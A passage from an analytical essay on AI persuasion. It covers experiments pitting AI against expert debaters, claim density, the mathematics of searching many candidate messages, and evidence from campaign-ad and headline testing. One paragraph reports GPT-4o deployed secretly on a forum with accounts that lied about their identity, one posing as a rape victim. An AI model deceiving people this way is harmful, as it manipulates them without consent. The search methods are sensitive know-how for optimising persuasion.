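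Canvassers had a better chance in the last experiment, which tested fundraising. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and the task was to persuade people to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. The gap was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. (The first version of the paper put it at 10.8, the figure Clark reported.) Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donation decisions. The objection is fair, because someone can give away half of an unexpected pound without much thought but has to weigh a monthly donation against expenses such as rent.

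### The AI that had to write like a human

The average AI reply was 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out how much of the AI's lead came from these differences, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' length and speed.

The speed was easy to fix with a delay. Length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far and p the share of the conversations already held, the next target is

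(E − p × M) / (1 − p).

Suppose the target average is 51 words per reply and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its target for the remaining conversations is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average to 51 if the model complies. In the end, the slowed-down AI wrote 55 words per reply and took 92 seconds.

The slower AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 (interval −1.7 to +1.6). Listeners found it more human, but their ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by between 6 and 7 points.

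The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the logarithm of this number accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect. Claim count predicted the effect better than word count did. The claims' accuracy didn't seem to matter, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones made the prediction worse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports no consistent advantage for the truth in conversations about conspiracy theories.

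Researchers don't yet know why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may also be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Other explanations for AI's lead have less support. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won their quiz partly by sounding certain, with words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the later experiments AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per chat as the humans in the quiz, which may also have helped it there. The humans' choice of style doesn't explain the gap either. They relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and did no better in these than when they relied on facts.

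Claim density can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. They still tied with the slowed-down AI, which made 12, so the best humans were more persuasive per claim. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, the difference again favored humans, by 1.4 points, though its interval just includes zero.

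### Why the levelling off did not hold in conversation

The model-size experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues limited both human and AI writers to about 200 words. This kept AI from writing more than people, an advantage that later proved decisive. The length and speed limits on the slowed-down AI also removed that advantage, and in both cases AI was about as persuasive as skilled humans. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,760 words, nearly nine times the length of one message in the model-size experiment.

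Conversation alone probably isn't enough to give AI a lead. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages from AI were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Conversation may help mainly because people put up with more text when it arrives in instalments and responds to what they have just said. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a 1,760-word essay, so nobody knows how much of the effect an essay that long would have had.

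The models and their instructions had changed too. Before the contests with experts, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Better prompts raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and extra training after a model's basic training (covered in a later section) raised it by up to 51%. Both had more effect than larger models or personalization. They worked by getting the model to use more information, but they also made its claims less accurate. The contests with experts used the prompt that had worked best in that study.

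AI's later lead over expert humans doesn't contradict the diminishing returns to model size. Researchers had stopped relying on larger models and instead increased the amount of information in each conversation, which also has diminishing returns.

### How far more claims could go

The slowed-down AI gives a rough idea of how fast the returns diminish. Going from 37 claims to 12 is a drop by a factor of 3.1, and log₂(3.1) is about 1.6, so the AI lost 1.6 doublings. If the whole loss of 4.2 points came from having fewer claims, each doubling is worth

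4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points.

An AI that makes c claims would then have an effect of

13.9 + 2.6 × log₂(c / 37).

With 74 claims, the AI would reach 16.5 points, and with 148 claims, about 19. To double its effect to 28 points, it would need more than 1,500 claims in one conversation.

These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. The slowed-down AI also wrote shorter replies and kept people waiting for a minute and a half each time, and either could account for some of the 4.2 points it lost. Comparing unrestricted AI with the coached debaters gives a lower figure of 1.4 points per doubling, since the AI made about eight times as many claims, or three doublings, and led by 4.1 points. No group in the experiments made many more than 37 claims, so the formula may not hold above that number.

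A listener would run out of time to read long before reaching 1,500 claims. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. If the AI wrote six replies, the listener had about 1,760 words to read, which takes a little over seven minutes at an ordinary adult speed of 240 words a minute. That leaves less than seven minutes for thinking and typing. Reading twice as much text would take the whole conversation.

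The AI could also pack its claims more tightly. The slowed-down version made a claim about every 28 words, while the unrestricted version made one every 48. Someone who did nothing but read for 14 minutes could get through about 3,360 words, or 120 claims at the tighter rate. By the formula, that would add about 4.4 points, and at 1.4 points per doubling it would add 2.4. So even with an unrealistically patient reader, more information would bring the effect of a 14-minute text chat to between 16 and 18 points. To go much higher, a persuader would need more of the reader's time or better claims.

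### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. In the studies on policy issues, 2,782 people replied, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

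Most of the effect had gone. AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points was distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the humans' 0.4 points was not. In the donation study, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

The lasting effect is unlikely to come from people moving the slider to please the researchers, since few would still do that on a question about railway policy ten months later. It also counts against the idea that AI overwhelms people with text they never properly take in. Psychologists expect opinions formed with little thought to fade faster, but AI's effect shrank by no larger a share than the humans' did.

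The decay matters less when the decision is near, since a conversation on the eve of a vote only needs to work for a day. A persuader who wants a lasting change would have to talk to the person again, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### The ceiling that AI passed

AI has passed the observed human ceiling only in short text chats between strangers, on policy opinions and small gifts, and some of the experiments' rules made that ceiling lower than it might have been. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared paragraphs could send far more claims per minute than any debater in the experiments. If making more claims is what persuades people, that worker might close part of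 the gap, although the prepared paragraphs would fit each listener less well than an AI's replies.

Linch doubts that the lead extends much beyond the laboratory and places AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and creating ideologies, between that of a median human and a median professional. Tadepalli finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world. Both may be right even if the experiments are sound, because people paid to take part in a 14-minute chat read the messages they receive, while most people delete messages from strangers.

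Linch also gives a reason to think that laboratory studies can understate how persuasive AI is. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments like those posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model secretly on the forum itself, and it reached the 98th. The first figure measures ratings, while the second measures changed minds. The secret accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. Neither the humans nor the AI had that advantage in the controlled experiments.

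AI won by drawing on a great deal of knowledge and writing very fast. When it had to write at a debater's length and speed, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater. Most forecasts of superpersuasion described something different. The AI didn't rehearse on a simulated audience, work on anyone for months or test thousands of messages on real people, and the only search involved was the researchers' earlier comparison of prompts.

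## How much is gained by searching through more messages

A machine that writes a message every second can produce ten thousand in an afternoon. The simplest way to use that speed is best-of-n selection, which means writing n messages, scoring them and using the one that scores highest. Sceptics reply that each further round of search yields less, and under common assumptions they are right. It's possible to work out how much less, and what would have to be different about persuasion for a very long search to be worthwhile.

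### The best of n messages

Suppose the persuasive effects of the candidate messages follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how much the effects vary from message to message. If the average message moves listeners by 6 points and σ is 1 point, about two thirds of messages have effects between 5 and 7 points.

With perfect scoring, the best of n candidates beats the average one by

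E(n) × σ,

where E(n) is the average height of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. At σ = 1, a perfect search through a million messages would therefore turn a 6-point effect into nearly 11. That is worth having, since AI led the coached debaters by only 4.1 points. But the first ten candidates supply 1.5 points of the gain and the last 990,000 supply only 1.0. Doubling what 100 candidates give takes more than two million.

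The reason is that the tail of a bell curve thins out very fast. The chance that a message beats the average by more than x standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of n should be near the height that about one candidate in n reaches, where n × e^(−x²/2) = 1. Solving for x gives

x = √(2 ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This rule has the right shape but runs too high. It gives 3.0 for 100 candidates, not 2.5, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways of computing E(n), dismisses it as hopeless for small samples.

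### Choosing on noisy scores

Real scores contain luck. If m people read a message and their answers have a standard deviation of d, the message's average score has a standard error of s = d/√m, the typical distance between the score and the true effect. Scores then vary more than true effects do, with a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), and only a share σ²/(σ² + s²) of the winner's lead is real. Multiplying the two gives the true gain:

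E(n) × σ × σ/√(σ² + s²).

The last factor is the cost of noise. It is 1 when scores are perfect and approaches 0 when they are mostly luck.

Suppose σ is 1 point, individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a million test subjects are split equally among 1,000 candidate messages. Each message then gets 1,000 test subjects, so s is 25/√1,000 = 0.79 points and the noise factor is 1/√(1 + 0.625) = 0.78. The true gain is 3.24 × 0.78, or about 2.5 points.

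| Candidates | Readers per message | Gain with perfect scores | True gain | How far ahead the winner seems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 10.4 |

With a million test subjects, going from 1,000 candidate messages to 10,000 makes the result worse, because each message then gets only a hundred readers, too few to distinguish a good message from one that scored well by chance. The best single-round plan is to test about 400 messages on 2,500 people each, which gains 2.65 points. Going much higher requires more people as well as more messages. A hundred million subjects and 10,000 messages would bring the gain to 3.7 points.

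The last column shows the winner's curse, the tendency of the top scorer in a noisy test to be worse than its score suggests. With 10,000 candidates, the winner appears to beat the average by 10.4 points but actually beats it by 1.4, even if nobody cheats. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse: how far the winner's score exceeds its own true effect, how far it exceeds the true effect of the best candidate, and how much the searcher loses by not picking that candidate. The third equals the first minus the second. In the row for 1,000 candidates, the three quantities are 1.6, 0.9 and 0.7 points.

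Someone who only wants the best message can ignore most of this. Multiplying each score's distance from the average by σ²/(σ² + s²) corrects the forecast (10.4 × 0.14 is about 1.4), but when all the tests are the same size, the same message still ranks first. The curse matters more to anyone judging reports of messages with huge effects. If somebody tests thousands of texts and announces one such result, the sensible response is to ask for a fresh test of that text alone.

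### Sending more readers to the promising messages

Splitting the subjects equally among the messages is wasteful, because most subjects then read messages that had no chance of being the best. Adaptive allocation first tests each message on a few subjects, drops the weak ones, and uses the remaining subjects to test the rest.

In the same example, suppose the searcher tests 2,500 messages on half a million people, then tests the top 250 on the other half million. By a rough calculation, the gain is 3.0 points. Dividing all million people equally among the 2,500 messages in a single round would give 2.2. Further rounds would help a little more, but however the readers are allocated, the gain can't exceed the 3.5 points that perfectly accurate scores for all 2,500 messages would give.

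The searcher still has to decide how many candidates to start with. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) describes a method called Hyperband that removes the need to choose. It runs the elimination with 2 candidates, then 4, then 8 and so on, each time with the same budget. This takes more subjects, but the searcher doesn't need to know the distribution in advance. Adaptive testing isn't always worth the extra effort. In *Test & Roll* (2018), a study of marketing experiments, a simple fixed test did nearly as well as a fully adaptive one under a wide range of conditions. Adaptive testing should help most when there are thousands of candidates and nearly all are mediocre.

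All these numbers scale with σ. The value of 1 point is an assumption, which the next section checks against experiments that test many messages on real people. The formula also assumes that errors are random. A simulated audience can score a million messages without recruiting anyone, but it may make the same mistake every time, and more scoring won't average that out.

### If a few messages are far better than the rest

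The diminishing returns so far come from the bell curve. Some quantities, such as the sizes of cities or fortunes, have a much heavier tail, in which rare cases are enormous. A common model is the power law, in which the chance that a message's effect exceeds x is

(x₀/x)^α

for all x above some starting value x₀. The exponent α sets how heavy the tail is, and a smaller α means a heavier one. About one candidate in n exceeds x when n × (x₀/x)^α = 1, so the best of n grows as n^(1/α). At α = 3, searching through a thousand times as many messages makes the best one ten times as strong.

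The next table compares a bell curve with a distribution that has a power-law tail with α = 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The table assumes perfect scoring, and the heavy-tailed column gives the median because a few extreme cases would distort the mean.

| Candidates | Best message, bell curve | Best message, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
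| 10,000 | 3.9 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 67 |

The difference is very small up to a hundred candidates and enormous by ten thousand. So an experiment with a few dozen messages can measure σ fairly well and still provide almost no evidence about what a search through a million would find. Tails are hard to tell apart even with more data. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a paper on A/B tests of story feeds, simulated a power law with α = 3 and a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, and found curves of much the same shape.

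Heavy tails also weaken the case against testing many messages on few people. With 100 readers per message, s is 2.5 points, and the luckiest of 10,000 ordinary messages will seem about 10 points better than average. A message that is really 14.5 points better than average would usually still score highest.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, worked out when a company should prefer many small tests to a few big ones. In their model, a company has a pool of ideas and a limited number of users to test them on, and adopts every idea that looks worthwhile. Many small tests are better when α is below 3, and a few big ones are better when it is above 3. A small test can detect only outliers several standard errors above the rest. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so it can detect smaller outliers too. Adding up the value of these outliers shows that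 a test on m users is worth an amount proportional to m^((α − 1)/2), as long as m is small. Doubling the users multiplies a test's value by 2.8 at α = 4, so concentrating them is better, but by only 1.4 at α = 2, so spreading them over more ideas is better.

An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), estimates α from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which averaged around 20 million users each. The estimate is between 1 and 2, which is a very heavy tail. At α = 1.5, searching through a thousand times as many messages would multiply the best result by a hundred.

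Applying that number to persuasion would be a mistake. Bing's engineers were changing things like search rankings, not people's opinions, and the researchers warn in their draft against applying the result to newer products or quite different settings. Technical faults can also produce a few freak results that look like a heavy tail, though the researchers chose their data to limit this. And a search engine can adopt a hundred good ideas at once, while a persuader choosing one message benefits from only one. The Bing study does show that people who test thousands of ideas can't just assume the effects follow a bell curve.

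Thin tails don't always favour big tests either. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted bell curves to the results of Netflix experiments and used the same model with a pool of 250 million users. They concluded that if tests cost nothing, the company should run many more of them, with fewer users in each. Even a small share of that many users is enough to measure an idea fairly well.

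No tail can extend forever on a bounded scale. A group that starts at 40 out of 100 can't rise by 67 points, so the last entry in the heavy-tailed column is impossible for them. The power law would have to stop holding somewhere below the listener ceiling. Bing's measure is also bounded, since nobody can succeed in more than 100% of their searches.

Near a ceiling, returns diminish in another way. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) covers searches like this, with too many options to try them all and a finite best possible value. If the chance of drawing a message within a distance g of the ceiling is proportional to g^β, the best of n messages falls short of the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to n^(−1/β). At β = 2, drawing a hundred times as many messages cuts the remaining gap to a tenth. A heavy tail can't raise the ceiling, but it could greatly reduce the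 number of messages needed to get close to it.

### Improving a message step by step

Best-of-n selection doesn't use the results from earlier messages to write later ones. A human copywriter would write ten letters, keep the best and try changes to it, rather than write 10,000 unrelated letters. A machine can work the same way. The formulas for independent draws then no longer apply, because each round starts from a better message than the last.

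How much this helps depends on how much a revised message inherits from the original. Let ρ be the correlation between the effect of a message and the effect of a slightly changed version. Suppose effects follow a bell curve overall, scoring is perfect, and in each round the searcher writes ten variants of the current message and keeps the best variant. If the current message is h standard deviations above average, the next one will be at about

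ρh + 1.54 × √(1 − ρ²).

The first term is what the variants inherit, and the second is the gain from picking the best of ten. Over repeated rounds, their sum approaches a limit of 1.54 × √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations. Ten first drafts and 20 rounds of revision, 210 messages in all, reach that limit, but 210 independent drafts would reach 2.8. With ρ = 0.9, the same 210 messages reach 6.1, and matching that would take about a billion independent drafts.

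So under this model the sceptic's curve of diminishing returns can be badly wrong even when the tail is thin. But the calculation overstates the searcher's gains near the ceiling, because it assumes that a message six standard deviations above average is as easy to vary as a mediocre one, which can't stay true there. Noise also becomes more of a problem, because at ρ = 0.9 the variants differ by only 0.44σ, and the searcher needs about five times as many readers per variant to choose among them as reliably as among fresh drafts.

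There is also reason to doubt that ρ is always high. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studied a persuader who has a list of true facts and chooses which to mention. Thirty facts allow about a billion selections. He proved that deciding whether any selection raises the listener's belief in a claim above a given level is NP-complete. Checking a proposed selection is quick, but no known method quickly finds one that works in every case, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

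The search is difficult because facts can change each other's meaning. In the bridge example, the councillor isn't alarmed if he learns only that the old bridge contains steel from a certain foundry. He also isn't alarmed if he learns only that inspectors have found cracks in every bridge built with that foundry's steel, because he doesn't know that this concerns his town. He is alarmed only when he learns both facts. A search that adds one fact at a time, and keeps it only if it helps, would discard both.

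Wojtowicz's proof is about the worst case, and he points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. The proof can also support arguments both for and against a ceiling. If strong selections of facts are hard to find, a machine may miss them, but human persuaders are also more likely to have missed them so far.

### The piranha problem

In both the heavy-tailed and stepwise cases, there could be very strong messages that nobody has found yet. A statistical argument, used mostly against dubious findings in psychology, gives a reason to expect few of them.

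Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2025), in *The Piranha Problem*, start from published claims that all sorts of small things sway voters, among them shark attacks and the results of local college football games. Each claim may sound possible alone. But if many such influences were large, they would interfere with one another, as piranhas in one tank would eat each other, and no study could find a stable effect of any of them. In its simplest form, if p independent influences each have a correlation of at least τ with the same outcome, then

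τ ≤ 1/√p.

The square of an influence's correlation with the outcome is the share of the outcome's variation that it accounts for. If the influences are independent, these shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the correlation can be at most 0.5 for each of four equally strong influences and at most 0.1 for each of a hundred.

In a famous experiment that later failed to replicate, students walked 13% more slowly after reading words associated with old age. If 100 unrelated stimuli had effects that large, a person's walking speed would routinely rise or fall by a factor of 1.8 for no reason they could notice.

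This rules out a mind with many weaknesses that anybody might exploit by accident. It doesn't rule out one strong message, since with p = 1 the limit on the correlation is 1. The constraint is on how common such messages are among those that people actually meet. If one message in a thousand could shift anyone's opinion by 30 points, a person who met 50 attempts at persuasion a day would have their mind changed dramatically about every 20 days, which doesn't happen. If the figure were one in a million, they would meet such a message about once in 55 years, and nobody would notice. A search through a million candidates would still probably include one, although a single-round test with 100 readers per message would need 100 million people.

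A persuader might instead combine many moderate influences into one strong message. Tosh and colleagues consider 20 yes-or-no inputs, each worth 0.5 on the logistic scale (the logarithm of the odds). Switching all of them from unfavourable to favourable would add 10, enough to raise someone's chance of doing something from 1% to 99%. They find this unrealistic in fields such as marketing and voting, and conclude that the effects must be smaller or partly cancel out.

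The arithmetic alone doesn't establish that conclusion. If the 20 inputs vary independently in everyday life, their combined effect is typically about 1.1 in either direction, which moves an even chance to about 75% or 25%. All 20 line up in favour by chance about once in a million cases. People's choices could therefore look moderately stable even if someone who deliberately lined up all the inputs would have enormous influence. If the effects simply add, 20 A/B tests are enough to find the right setting for each input.

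*The piranha and the polypill* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine. A polypill combines low doses of several heart drugs. Nobody in the ordinary population takes them all together, but that doesn't show that the combination would fail. The returns still diminish. If each drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 20%, the first lowers a 2% risk by 0.4 percentage points, and the third lowers the remaining risk by only 0.26. The author also finds it quite reasonable to assume that simple interventions in social science can't have a very large total effect, but this is an assumption of the piranha argument that the theorems don't prove.

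The argument has more force against the search itself. If influences interact strongly, a message's effect depends on the rest of the listener's situation. Tosh and colleagues suggest that an effect of 13% in one experiment might be −18% in another. A message that wins a test in March may owe its win to that week's news. Let κ be the standard deviation of the part of a message's effect that belongs only to the conditions of the test, and let σ now stand for the part that carries over. The gain that survives in new conditions is

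E(n) × σ × σ/√(σ² + κ² + s²).

Testing each message on more readers reduces the measurement error, s, but not κ, the variation in a message's effect between settings. If κ is as large as σ, the spread in the messages' average effects, then even with unlimited readers the message that tests best out of a million gains 3.4σ in a new setting, compared with 4.9σ if conditions never changed. The 3.4σ is little more than a perfect search through 1,000 messages would gain under unchanging conditions.

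## Large-scale testing of messages on real people

The gain from searching through messages depends on σ, the spread in their effects. The calculations so far have assumed that σ is 1 point. Political campaigns, publishers and advertisers have tested messages on real people for years, and researchers can now use several of their archives to replace that assumption with measured values.

### From drafts to a winner

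Upworthy, an American website known for its headlines, tested every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how writers and editors drafted several "packages" for an article, each with its own headline or picture. The website showed each visitor one package at random and counted the clicks. Editors watched the counts and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. Then they either published a winner across the site or wrote new packages and tested again. Stopping a test this way makes the winner's curse worse, because a lucky early lead can end the test.

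Random assignment can also fail without anyone noticing. From June 2013 to January 2014, a cache (a store of saved web pages) apparently gave every visitor the same package for a while, then switched to another, so different audiences saw the packages at different times. In a later correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that the problem may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive.

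Campaigns usually test their ads in online surveys. Swayable, a company that runs such tests, shows each respondent either one of the campaign's videos or an unrelated video, such as one about texting while driving. It then asks how likely the respondent is to vote for the candidate. The campaign can then spend its money on the ad that did best.

### How much messages differ

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans, in 59 experiments over 29 weeks. Watching an ad moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with watching an ad for car insurance. The standard deviation across experiments was 2 points, but most weekly samples had only 1,000 people. A statistical test couldn't rule out that all the ads worked equally well and the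 differences were due to chance.

It takes more data to separate real differences from luck. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, got it from Swayable. Their archive covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, in which 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaign organisations tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people. It includes every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran, so no campaign could hide an embarrassing result. The researchers estimated how much variation chance alone would produce and took it out. What remained was a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. (The article's text has 1.5 for 2018, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct.)

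The next table puts these spreads into the best-of-n formula. The last three columns give the gain over an average ad, in percentage points.

| Election | Average ad | σ | Four ads, tested as campaigns did | Best single-round test with a million viewers | Perfect search through a million ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
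| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Campaigns tested about four ads per experiment, on 350 to 720 people each. The calculation again uses a standard deviation of 25 points for individual answers. In the presidential race, the ads differed so little that which one won was mostly luck, and a typical test gained about a tenth of a point. Even a perfect search through a million ads would have raised the effect only from 0.8 points to 2.3. The assumed σ of 1 point was reasonable for the 2018 races, but about three times too high for a presidential one.

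Behavioural scientists run a similar test called a megastudy, which compares many messages in one large experiment, so the differences can't come from studying different people in different ways. Hewitt and colleagues cite one by Milkman and colleagues (2022), which tested 22 messages promoting flu vaccination. All of them worked, with effects of 1 to 3 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, 22 of them would typically span about 3.8 standard deviations, so a span of 2 points suggests a σ of about 0.5 points, and less after allowing for noise.

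Headlines seem to differ much more. The Upworthy archive has 150,817 packages, which visitors saw 538 million times and clicked on 1.5% of the time. According to *LOLA* (2024), an average test had between four and five packages, each with 3,569 views and 54 clicks. Chance alone makes a count of 54 vary by about 7 (√54), so two headlines had to differ by nearly 40% for the difference to be statistically clear in an average test. Yet Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found a statistically clear difference between two headlines in 67% of the tests they examined from October 2014 onwards. Four headlines allow six comparisons, so chance would produce such a difference in perhaps a fifth of tests. In one test, on an article about Batman's mental health, 1.20% of viewers clicked on one headline and 0.27% on another.

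If 1.5% of people click on a headline, a version that gets 40% more clicks adds 0.6 percentage points. That is close to the effect of an ad that adds half a point to a candidate's support, although the 40% sounds far more impressive. In both cases, the better message makes a difference to about one person in 200.

### Winners that last and patterns that don't

A tested message is only useful if it still works when the campaign runs it. There is fairly good evidence that test results hold over weeks or months. Coppock and colleagues retested some of their ads in other weeks of the 2016 race and found about the same effects. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

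General lessons about what persuades people lasted less well. Research assistants coded the Swayable ads for about 30 features, such as whether the ad was negative, aimed to make viewers angry, or used ordinary people as speakers. Features associated with stronger effects in 2018 often weren't in 2020. The only finding that held up in every election it covered was that pushier ads did more for a candidate's popularity in both sets of 2020 races, and it didn't hold for voting intentions. A campaign can therefore use testing to find a good ad for this year's election, but would have to repeat almost all of the work for the next one.

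Upworthy's headlines were more predictable. Jung and An trained a fairly small language model on tests from before October 2014 and used it to predict the results of later ones. When one of two headlines clearly did better, the model picked it 86.5% of the time. The website and its type of article had stayed much the same, which probably made this easier than predicting a new election. The model also read the full text, while the study of political ads relied on a short list of traits. Political persuasion may have lasting patterns that such a list is too crude to capture.

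### Clicks, survey answers and votes

Testers tend to measure whatever they can count quickly. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI to write ads that get clicks, although advertisers ultimately want purchases. They explain that purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two versions, when a share p of viewers act, a tester needs about

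16 × p(1 − p)/δ²

viewers per version. With a click rate of 3.1% and an improvement of 6.7%, that is about 110,000 people. Suppose one click in 50 leads to a purchase. Detecting the same relative improvement in purchases would then take 5.7 million people per version.

A quick measure is a good substitute only if it ranks messages in roughly the same order as the outcome that matters. Let r be the correlation between a message's effect on the quick measure and its effect on the real outcome. If both follow bell curves, choosing the best of n by the quick measure improves the real outcome by

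r × E(n) × σ,

where σ is the spread in real effects. At r = 0.5, half the gain is lost, however many people take part.

Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of whether the differences between ads in surveys carry over to votes. Such a test would need field experiments on a large number of ads. But they cite a review by O'Keefe in which the messages that did best in surveys were usually also the best at changing behaviour. This gives some reason to expect a fairly high r, though the effects of the ads that work best at first may also fade fastest.

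The effects are much smaller outside surveys. For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an ad's effect is about a hundred times smaller in the field, 0.015 points compared with 1.5. A survey respondent has agreed to watch the video and gives an opinion minutes later, while a voter may leave the room during the ad and has weeks to forget it. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field test of digital ads that were shown more than 1.1 million times. Using precinct-level election results, they found that the ads had changed the Democratic share of the vote very little.

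Small effects can still be worth paying for. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that gains one vote for every $200 it spends on untested ads. With $5 million, it would gain 25,000 votes. If it put a little over a tenth of the money into making and testing more ads, it would gain about 15,000 more. A campaign with $1 million would gain 5,000 votes without testing and only about 1,600 more with it, because it can't afford as much testing. The simulation assumes that the differences between ads shrink in the field by the same factor as their average effect.

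### Letting a model write the candidates

Jiang and colleagues used past clicks to improve the model that writes the ads. They collected Facebook ads that differed only in their text and trained one model to predict which text would get more clicks. They then trained a second model, AdLlama, to write text that the first model scored highly. For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got suggestions from either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads.

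AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error in the paper implies a range from under 1% to about 13% for that increase. Part of the gain may come from having more ads to choose from rather than from better writing, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Facebook favours the versions that perform well.

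A newer system, also at Meta, tests AI-written messages live (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026, *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*). It started with human-written promotional emails. A language model wrote five alternatives to an email, and a predictor trained on old A/B tests ranked them. The language model then used the ranking to write five more. After many such runs and a human review, the system tested 40 AI-written emails against 10 human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients. It divided the first batch of recipients equally among the emails, then assigned later batches mostly to the emails that seemed likely to be the best.

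Recipients opened the best AI email 45.1% more often than the best human one. In two smaller trials, one with another email and one with phone notifications, the best AI message led by 36.2% and 46.7%. The live test was essential, because the email the predictor ranked first among the 50 came 43rd.

AI wrote all six of the best emails, but this is weak evidence that it writes better ones. It wrote 40 of the 50 entries, so it would take the top six places about a quarter of the time even if the two groups were equally good. Most of the AI's emails were also unremarkable, since only 22 of the 50 entries beat the average human email. The size of the lead is more striking. The paper's figures imply that the best human email did only about 2% better than the average human one, while the best AI email did nearly 50% better. This looks more like a heavy tail than a bell curve, though only for how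 often people opened the emails. An email can get people to open it by promising more than it contains, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether anyone bought anything.

In both Meta projects, the search ended after one cycle. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, so that the system could try styles no advertiser has used. This would be much closer to the continuous search that forecasts of superpersuasion describe.

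### What decades of testing can rule out

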